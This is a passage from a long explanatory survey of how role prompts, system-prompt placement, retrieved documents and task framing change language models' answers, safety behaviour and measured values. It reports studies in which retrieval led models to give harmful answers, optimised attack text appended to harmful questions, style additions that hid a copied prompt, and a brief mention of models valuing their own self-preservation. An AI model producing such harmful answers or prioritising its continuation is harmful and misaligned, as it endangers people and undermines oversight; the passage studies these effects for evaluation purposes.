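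Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured how a role prompt changes a model's activations. They asked models the same 90 questions under each of six occupational roles, with 15 questions from the role's own field and 75 from outside it. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the role prompt, then averaged the differences into a *role vector*. Thirty repeats gave nearly the same vector, even with random sampling. The vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who would answer many questions alike, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, where 0 degrees means the same direction.

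The role prompts affected the models internally even when the role was hard to see in the text. At temperature 1, role-prompted Qwen gave coherent answers that were fully in role for 80.0% of questions from the role's field but 25.6% of other questions. Vectors built only from those other questions still pointed to the right role for all six roles in Qwen and five of six in Llama. So an evaluator who asks a simulated lawyer about cooking and gets an ordinary answer can't conclude that the role prompt has no effect on the model.

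To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the models' activations without a role prompt. In Qwen at temperature 1, this raised the share of successful answers from 9.3% to 32.0%, close to the result with the role prompt, while a random vector of the same size had no detectable effect. In Llama, the gain was 7.0 percentage points at temperature zero and undetectable at higher temperatures. Llama's vectors were as repeatable as Qwen's, so repeatability doesn't show that a vector controls the answer. Both models are small, and a single model judged all the answers.

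### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how system prompts affect whole answers, to find out whether a company could recognise a stolen system prompt from the outputs of a rival's chatbot. For each of eight benchmarks, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to stand in for a stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They ran 250 questions per benchmark through models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with three samples per question at temperature 0.7. They report 288,000 responses across all pairings of models and benchmarks.

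They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning and wording. They then calculated how much of the variation in similarity between embeddings was associated with the choice of prompt. Their statistic, η² (eta squared), is the variation between the prompts' averages divided by the total variation:

η² = variation between prompts / (variation between prompts + variation within prompts)

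Suppose answers under three prompts have average similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These averages have a variance of 0.0067. If the scores under each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.15, the variance within prompts is 0.0225 and η² is 0.23. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same averages give an η² of 0.73. A high η² can therefore mean that prompts make a large difference or that little else varies.

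Prompt choice explained 24.4% of the variation on average, but 42.9% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and only 1.7% for MMLU. Chen and colleagues suggest that different prompts elicit different styles of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, whereas many MMLU questions have a standard answer that any prompt will produce. The average covers seven benchmarks and excludes an eighth, on legal contracts, because a loading error paired its prompts with the wrong kind of text.

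The 24.4% depends on the three prompts, one of which set a different task and one of which closely copied another, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical answer a system prompt determines. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to a bare model might have a much smaller effect. The statistic also doesn't compare the effect of changing the prompt with that of changing the model. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites evidence that a task's narrative framing explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona does.

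Chen and colleagues then tested whether they could recognise the copied prompt. They scored each question by how much closer the suspect's answers were to the original's than answers given under the unrelated prompt. They report *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen question answered under the copy scores higher than one answered under the unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models, so some of what a prompt adds to an answer carries over to another model.

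The wording of the prompt mattered less than its function. On Claude, the AUC stayed at 0.889 or above on six benchmarks even after another model had completely rewritten the prompt. But a short addition that changed the style of the answers could hide the copy. Chen and colleagues tried three additions on Claude, with 50 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| Text added before the copied prompt | AUC on MMLU | AUC on MNLI |
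|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.792 | 0.958 |
| Instruction to use a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The answers are short and have a fixed structure, so much of the difference between two prompts' answers is in their style. A formal tone replaces that style and leaves little else to match, so the AUC falls almost to chance. MMLU answers contain more subject matter, which remains when the tone changes.

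Chen and colleagues could recognise a prompt on MMLU even though prompt choice explained only 1.7% of the variation there. The η² calculation behind that figure counts differences between questions as unexplained variation, which can swamp a small effect of the prompt. The matching test compares answers to the same question, so a small effect can still show up if it is consistent.

### Do expert roles make a model more accurate?

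Users have long told chatbots to act as experts in the hope of better answers. In an early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve results compared with using no persona.

Personas can still change a model's answers. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and dataset, so the variation was more than the usual sensitivity to wording.

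*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Very specialised expert personas made Gemma-2-27B worse in 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

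Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. Adding sentences such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green" reduced it by almost 30 points in the worst case. Depending on the model, these details had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks. These percentages come from the worst of twelve names or six colours, which makes harm easier to find than an average would. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more robust. Evaluators can't assume that a sentence unrelated to the question has no effect on a score.

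Hu and colleagues found that expert personas lowered average accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given the persona of a mathematics expert. They suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this by examining the network's internal workings.

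The same personas improved scores on open-ended tasks where tone and structure matter, such as writing and extracting information, and longer personas helped more on these tasks. This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. An expert persona may make an answer look more professional without making it more likely to be right, and a judge who rewards presentation will score that answer differently from someone checking it against an answer key.

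By contrast, *reasoning-distilled* models, which developers train on another model's worked reasoning, scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona. A matching expert persona helped no more than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra context rather than to the expertise in the prompt.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result for role prompts in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step, and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The combined prompt beat both a plain question and a plain question with "Let's think step by step" in about two thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

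The method favours the role prompts, however, because Khan and colleagues report the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark, chosen from at least six for most models. The algebra benchmark AQuA-RAT has 254 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points. If six prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still appear about 4 points better than average by chance. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests and advise caution about small gains.

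The largest gains and losses from role prompts may come partly from answer format. Gemma3-12b's score on AQuA-RAT rose from 23% to 67% with a role prompt. The 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but the model probably didn't lack the mathematics, because it scored 85% or more on GSM8K without any role. More likely, the scoring program, which searches the text for an answer in the expected form, misread its ordinary answers. Gemma2-9b scored only 4% on AQuA-RAT when prompted to act as a poet. This is far below what random guessing with clearly marked answers would score, so most of its answers were probably in a form that the program couldn't score.

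These studies don't support a general rule that assigning a model an expert role improves accuracy. The average effect is usually small and can be negative, but the effect on a particular model and task can be large. Expert roles are therefore another part of the setup whose effect depends on the model.

### Bias from roles and from descriptions of the user

Personas can also bring out social biases. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reviews this research, including a study that gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics and tested them on 24 reasoning datasets. It concludes that personas tend to improve reasoning but make biased answers more likely. The newer accuracy results cast doubt on the claim that personas tend to improve reasoning.

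A prompt can describe the user instead of the model. Neumann and colleagues tested such prompts on six commercial models from 2024, using 50 demographic descriptions. They told each model who the user was, asked it to describe each of the 50 groups, and used a classifier to score the negative sentiment in the answers. They measured bias as the difference between the most and least negative descriptions of each group across users, averaged over all groups.

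A system prompt can strongly affect the content of an answer. When the system prompt gave the user's identity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described political centrists to a socialist as people who preserve economic inequality, and to a nationalist as people without the courage to stand up for the nation's values. When the user's own message gave the identity instead, the descriptions were balanced and nearly the same.

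Smaller models sometimes answered as if the description of the user were their own role. One answer began "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand", although it was the user who had the condition. An operator who adds a user's personal details to a system prompt may therefore unintentionally assign the model a role.

### The same text in the system message and the user message

Moving an instruction from the system message to the user message changes the model's input even if the wording stays the same, because the instruction then comes later and follows a different marker. Many model developers also train their models to give system messages priority. OpenAI's published specification, for example, ranks the company's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's.

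Neumann and colleagues found more bias when the user's identity was in the system message than when it was in the user message. On their sentiment measure, the gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and each company's larger model had a bigger gap than its smaller one. GPT-4o-mini had practically no gap. In the ranking tasks, an explicit identity in the system message moved the order further from the baseline than one in the user message for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

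These results don't isolate the effect of placement, because the wording differed too. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system message gave the user's identity and included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could produce partisan descriptions of centrists. A test of placement alone would use the same wording in both positions.

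Whether instructions have more influence in the system prompt or the user message depends on the model. Eliav compared the two positions using formatting and content rules. With 160 rules, placing them in the user message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. In four of the five models, placement mattered at least as much as whether the rules were written as a list, a table or prose. Hu and colleagues also found that the placement of a persona mattered for Llama, which was highly optimised for system prompts, but made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

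Some chat templates have no place for a system message, which complicates comparisons between models. Evaluators who want to give every model the same instruction must either put it in the user message for all of them, which may suit some models better than others, or put it in different positions for different models.

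## How retrieved documents change a model's answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents that vary from question to question, whereas the operator's system prompt stays the same.

### From query to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits a collection of documents into short passages and builds a search index of them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method's name, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One network converted each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z). When a question x comes in, a second network converts it into a list of the same length, q(x). The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and gives each passage the probability

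p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The retriever also uses softmax, but over passages instead of tokens, and keeps the top five or ten. Other systems rank passages with BM25, a formula based on the words a passage shares with the query.

In Lewis and colleagues' system, the language model reads the question with one passage at a time. The probability of an answer y is a weighted average over the passages:

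p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Current systems usually put several passages into one prompt instead. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) write the response as G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where G is the model, i is an instruction such as "You should only use the following documents", D is the set of passages, q is the query, and ⊕ is the template that joins them. Search scores determine which passages enter the prompt, and the model's attention then determines how much each one affects the response.

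In the mixture formula, the order of the passages has no effect, and an answer's probability always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities it has under the individual passages. In a shared prompt, however, a model can combine two passages into an answer that neither supports alone, and order matters a great deal. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, gave Llama 2 one passage with the answer and ten similar passages without it. The model was right 37% of the time when the useful passage was next to the question, 26% when it was farthest away, and 22% when it was in the middle.

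### Why retrieval is harder to hold fixed than a system prompt

An evaluator can match a system prompt by copying one text, but matching retrieval requires the same index, document-splitting method, ranking method and number of passages. Even then, rewording a question can change which passages are retrieved. An and colleagues found this when they optimised attack text to append to harmful questions. The attacks worked well with the passages retrieved for the original question, but when the researchers searched again with the attack text included, the search returned different passages and the success rate fell.

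The index also changes over time. One of Lewis and colleagues' test questions was "Who is the President of Peru?" Suppose the retriever finds two passages, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first is an encyclopaedia entry that names Pedro Pablo Kuczynski in December 2016 and Martín Vizcarra in December 2018. The second is about the office itself and stays the same. With invented probabilities, the mixture formula gives:

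| | Weight | Kuczynski | Vizcarra | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passage, 2016 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| First passage, 2018 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Second passage, both years | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Answer with 2016 index** | | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| **Answer with 2018 index** | | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The total variation distance between the two answer distributions is 0.72, although the weights, instructions and temperature are the same. A two-sample test would usually reject equality with ten answers from each distribution.

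Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 82 offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, using a document index from each year. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. An evaluator who updated both the index and the answer key would therefore see the score move only from 70% to 68%, even though most of the answers had changed. If the evaluator updated the index but kept the old key, the score would fall from 70% to 12%.

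Live web search has the same problem, and outsiders can't keep the web's contents fixed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares models with no search, full web search and date-limited search. On yes/no questions that postdate its training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.57 without search, 0.67 with full search and 0.58 with the date limit. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48, 0.58 and 0.49, in the same order. Almost all of the gain came from pages that the date limit excluded, presumably because some of them reported the outcome.

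### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A retrieved passage may conflict with a fact the model learned in training. Which one the model's answer follows depends partly on its *attention heads*, the parallel units that carry out attention. Some heads mostly pass on information from the context, and others mostly promote remembered facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so researchers can't reliably control the outcome by adjusting one head.

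A network's design also affects how often a model repeats false information from its context. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that nine attention-based models repeated a false fact planted in a 31-line text an average of 91.1% of the time. Five state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary instead of looking back at each token, averaged 52.9%.

Instructions can matter even more than the model. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked about the fact. In one version, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In two others, the prompt told the model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The first two columns cover about 450 questions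 and the last two cover 100. All figures are the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the false answer:

| | False sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only" the document | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

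The ranking of the models depends on the column. After giving its own answer, DeepSeek adopted the false one less often than any other model, partly because it hedged in about a quarter of those cases. But when told to use its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer more often than any other model. The five models are indistinguishable under the "only the document" instruction. Models also adopted the false answer less often for well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure facts and 72% of the best-known ones.

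These figures overstate how often a document overrides a correct answer, because the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the document. If a model can't name a film's director without the document, adopting the document's answer doesn't replace a correct one.

Other studies use only questions that the model answers correctly unaided, and still find that wrong information in the prompt usually stops it from giving the right answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) kept each question fixed and changed only the facts supplied with it. With wrong facts in the prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%. Llama mostly abstained, and gave a wrong answer in only about 20% of cases. The knowledge was still available, though. Having the models write notes on what they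 knew before answering raised the rates to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found similar results when the wrong information came from a software tool instead of a passage. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their correct answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases where the tool returned a wrong one. When the models were wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. Varlamov and colleagues also tried three wordings of the instructions, and no ranking of the models held under all three.

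When models do answer from a misleading passage, they often repeat its error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) classifies 2,350 such answers from three small models. Of these, 59.6% gave the wrong name planted in the passage, 36.2% gave another wrong answer, and 4.3% were correct.

Older studies seem to disagree about how often models follow the document they are given. Jeripity Venkata cites one by Longpre and colleagues, in which models ignored the document about 47% of the time, and one by Xie and colleagues, in which they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests, without having tested it, that the difference comes from how the passages were made. Longpre's team swapped a name in an existing passage, which left the other details pointing to the original, whereas Xie's team used newly written, consistent passages. *Task Matters* (2025)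 supports this explanation only in part. Less plausible passages made models rely more on their own knowledge when the task called for that knowledge, but plausibility made little difference when the task required the document.

The number of wrong passages also matters. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered one, two or all three of the passages given to a Llama 3.1 8B model. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with unaltered passages, it failed to answer 36% correctly when one passage was altered, 54% with two and 72% with three. In many of these cases, the model abstained. With all three passages altered, only 15% of answers contained the false detail.

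Because models differ in how closely they follow passages, their ranking can depend on the quality of the search. Pham Van and Tran show that if a system treats passages the same way however reliable they are, its average score is a straight line in π, the share of passages that are right:

S(π) = π S(right) + (1 − π) S(wrong)

Suppose model A always follows the retrieved passage, while model B always answers from memory and is right 60% of the time. A's accuracy then equals the share of questions for which the search system finds the right passage. If that share is 90%, A scores 30 points higher than B, but if it is 50%, A scores 10 points lower.

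### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the facts and the search finds them. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of 200 questions correctly without retrieval and 58% with it. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several pages.

Retrieval can make a model less accurate on facts it already knows. The Llama model in Fasolino's study answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly without passages and 77.6% with them. Its accuracy fell on questions for which the search had missed the relevant passage. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as the team of the American football player Colin Kaepernick when it had no passages, but with them it replied "Not enough information", the response the prompt required when the passages lacked the answer. The six-point gap is uncertain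 because the study had only 37 distinct questions and the two conditions needed different instructions.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared five open-weight models on 1,000 harmless questions. Accuracy was 4% to 10% without documents and 82% to 92% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models ranked in the same order in both conditions, but four of them were within 1.7 points of each other without documents, so chance may explain some of the agreement. In a third condition, which mixed useful passages with distracting ones, accuracy was 20% to 33%, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from third place to last.

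A model's score with retrieval still includes some answers it gave from memory. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions for which the prompt lacked some necessary evidence. The models still answered 35% to 71% of these correctly on collections of prominent documents, but none on PubLayNet, a collection of pages from scientific articles. Two models with equal scores on prominent documents may therefore perform very differently on a company's private files.

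### Safety with and without retrieval

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged whether each response was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe responses markedly more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained an unsafe paragraph, and most models gave more unsafe responses even when every paragraph was safe. For seven of the models, the percentages of unsafe responses were:

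| | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

An and colleagues describe the ranking of the models as mostly consistent, and conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. The rank correlation between the rankings with and without retrieval is 0.83, and the same three models came last both times. The order changed considerably among the safer models, though. Llama-2-7B fell from first place to fourth and Llama-3-8B from third to sixth. These two and Claude were practically tied without documents, but with safe documents the Llama models gave unsafe responses about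 eleven times as often as Claude.

Gemma-7B rose from sixth place to second, but much of its apparent safety probably came from difficulty in using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often responding that the documents had no relevant information. The other ten models answered at least 63% correctly.

In a sample of unsafe responses to safe documents, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It sometimes also added dangerous details from its own knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. The instruction changed along with the documents, so the comparison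 doesn't isolate the documents' effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) likewise suggests that a "retrieve and answer" instruction may weaken safety instructions, and attributes the damage to the presence of retrieval rather than the amount of text. An and colleagues, by contrast, found that one document was enough to change behaviour but more documents made it worse.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these possibilities by choosing the passages themselves. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, with help from Claude, and tested five models on 346 of them under four conditions: no documents, passages that included the answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless passages. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct harmful answer:

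| | No documents | With the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

They also had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. By that measure, Phi was the safest model and Llama the second safest, with or without retrieval. Qwen was third safest without documents but the least safe when the passages contained the answer or covered the same topic. Without documents, Qwen refused one question about dispersing a chemical agent. Given related passages, it replied that they lacked the answer, then gave a method that did not come from them.

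For the other four models, related passages without the answer had little effect on harmfulness or reduced it, a much milder result than An and colleagues found. The questions may explain some of the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts from particular articles, so a related article often didn't help. Many of An and colleagues' requests were broader, such as asking for a misleading speech, and almost any related text gives a model material it can use for those. The studies also used different models and classifiers.

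### What random passages add as a control

Adding relevant passages makes the prompt longer, usually changes the instruction, and introduces a topic and perhaps the answer. Random passages keep the length and the instruction but remove the relevant content, so testing with them helps separate these effects. For Ministral, going from no documents to random ones lowered the rate of correct harmful answers by 25.1 points. Using passages on the right topic instead raised it by 17.9 points, and including the answer raised it by another 71.9. Comparing only the first and last conditions would show a rise of 64.7 points and miss the initial fall.

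All five models were safest with random passages, so a long prompt alone doesn't explain the loss of safety. But the models hadn't necessarily become more cautious. Without documents, Phi refused to discuss a method of causing fatal car accidents because it was harmful. With random passages, it refused because the documents were about gardening. An evaluator who counts refusals would score both the same, although the second is no evidence that Phi would refuse if the search found the answer.

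Random passages also show how strictly a model keeps to its documents. An and colleagues asked harmless questions with random paragraphs and told the models to use only those paragraphs, so a model that fully followed the instruction should have answered almost nothing correctly. Llama-3-8B scored 0.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9% and Phi-3-Medium 28.8%. The Llama model that Fasolino tested abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, even though it could answer most of the questions unaided. Low accuracy with irrelevant passages is therefore due more to following the instruction than to a lack of knowledge.

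A real search engine tends to return passages that look relevant even when they're mistakes, so random text is a poor substitute for those mistakes. In Mazuryk and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 scored 56% with only the passage that contained the answer. Adding ten random passages left its score at 56%, while adding ten similar passages without the answer lowered it to 37%. In both cases, the passage with the answer was next to the question.

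The control also depends on the rest of the wrapper. Mazuryk and colleagues were checking a claim by Cuconasu and colleagues that random passages can improve accuracy, by up to about 35%. They reproduced the effect with the original setup, which had no chat template, asked for answers of at most five tokens and cut responses off after fifteen. They then added a chat template, raised the limit to 100 tokens and removed the demand for very short answers, along with an option to reply that no answer was present. The table gives each model's accuracy with the answer-bearing passage alone and with 14 random passages added:

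| | Original, alone | Original, 14 random | Revised, alone | Revised, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

In the original setup, Llama 3 mostly produced placeholder text when it wasn't given random passages, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction, so adding the passages seemed to improve its accuracy by 53 points. With the revised setup, the benefit disappeared for every model. The ranking also changed. When given only the passage containing the answer, Llama 3 went from last place, 61 points behind the leader, to within 0.1 points of first.

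## How wrappers change measured values, preferences and safety behaviour

An evaluator can use an accuracy test's answer key to tell when a wrapper has made a model less accurate, but questions about values have no answer key. If a model favours one country in a news article and another in a video script, neither choice is an error, and the evaluator has to decide whether either one reflects the model's values.

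### The case for stable values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have values of their own, in the sense that their choices follow one consistent ranking of outcomes. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the results, so a model that always picks option A is scored as indifferent.

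They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses x 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 1, it chooses x 76% of the time. The method therefore treats inconsistent answers as noise around a fixed value.

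The fitted utilities matched models' choices more closely as the models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Linear formulas applied to a large model's activations predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

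The most striking results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N units of a good X by the curve a ln N + b. The number of units of X that are worth one unit of Y is then

N = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a_X)

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates grow exponentially with the utility gap, so a modest change in the gap can change them a lot. A gap of 2.3 times the slope a gives a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 3 times the slope gives twenty to one.

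These utilities had passed several robustness checks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) lists translation into seven languages, changes to capitalisation, phrasing and option labels, and unrelated text placed before the question. But in all of them the model is still answering a survey question, whereas in use it usually makes such choices while doing something else.

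### Five framings and 1.2 million choices

Trhlik and colleagues varied the *task framing*, the task in which a question is embedded. They put the same two-way choices into a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script, and compared these with a neutral version that contained only the question. In each framing, a line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to carry it out and choose. No framing gave the model a persona. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

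Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment followed up a finding by Kerche and colleagues that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the Global North. Five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, asking which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. With 105 pairs of countries, six questions, five framings, 20 repeats and both orders, each model answered 126,000 prompts. The researchers dropped the judgements that changed with the order of the countries, about a fifth of them. This share varied with the framing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent in 92% of judgements under the neutral framing and 72% under the Reddit framing.

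To compare two framings, they used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. For each pair of countries k, it takes the number of wins for the first country under one framing, aₖ, and subtracts the number expected if the framing made no difference, eₖ. It adds up these differences over all pairs and compares the total with its variance:

CMH = (Σₖ (aₖ − eₖ))² / Σₖ vₖ

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose Brazil beats Canada in 15 of 20 vlog scripts and 10 of 20 news articles. If the format made no difference, the expected number of Brazil wins in the vlog scripts would be 12.5. The excess is 2.5 and the variance is about 2.4, so the statistic is 2.6, which is not significant. Four pairs with the same excess give a statistic of 10.4, which is significant. The test is therefore good at detecting small shifts in a common direction, but it can completely miss a change in which some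 preferences rise and others fall. If two of the four pairs had moved the other way, the differences would have cancelled to zero.

Comparing ten pairs of framings across five models and six questions gave 300 tests. Of these, 111 (37%) were significant, compared with about 15 expected by chance alone. The share of significant tests was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for factual questions.

Trhlik and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts or changing the temperature affected Llama-3.3-70B much less than framing did. Framing made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and lowering the temperature from 1 to five other values in 8 of 150, or 5%, which is the rate expected by chance. At every temperature, the country rankings correlated at least 0.976 with those at temperature 1, and the average country moved by about half a position or less. The framing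 effects persisted at the four lower temperatures where they could be tested. A more sensitive test, on the countries' ranks, did detect an effect of paraphrasing, which significantly changed 8.9% of the ranks, compared with 35.6% for framing.

These checks also help with a possible flaw in the design. The researchers reached the open-weight models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, so different copies of the same model may have answered. That variation would also have affected the temperature and wording runs, but their results barely changed.

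The framing changed the measured bias too. The gap between the average ranks of the seven Northern and eight Southern countries can be at most 7.5, when every Northern country ranks above every Southern one. Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 7.5 on the factual questions in all five framings. On matters of taste, its gap was 2.68 in the neutral framing and 0.67 in the vlog. All five models favoured Northern countries more than their own average in the neutral framing and less in the vlog. An auditor who uses only the neutral framing therefore measures a Northern bias near the top of each model's range.

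### Which utilities moved

The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes, from owing someone $1 to nuclear war. Each model made 122,500 choices. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed. The rankings of all 50 had an average correlation of 0.96 between two framings, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom throughout.

Rankings were less stable when the outcomes were closer in value. Trhlik and colleagues found that 21.9% of ranks differed significantly between two framings. The share was 34% for saving animals, 24% for human life, 22% for the model's self-preservation and only 7% for world events. The human-life outcomes are one death prevented or one healthy year gained in each of seven regions. These are probably close in value, so a small shift can reorder them, whereas nuclear war is far from any other outcome in value.

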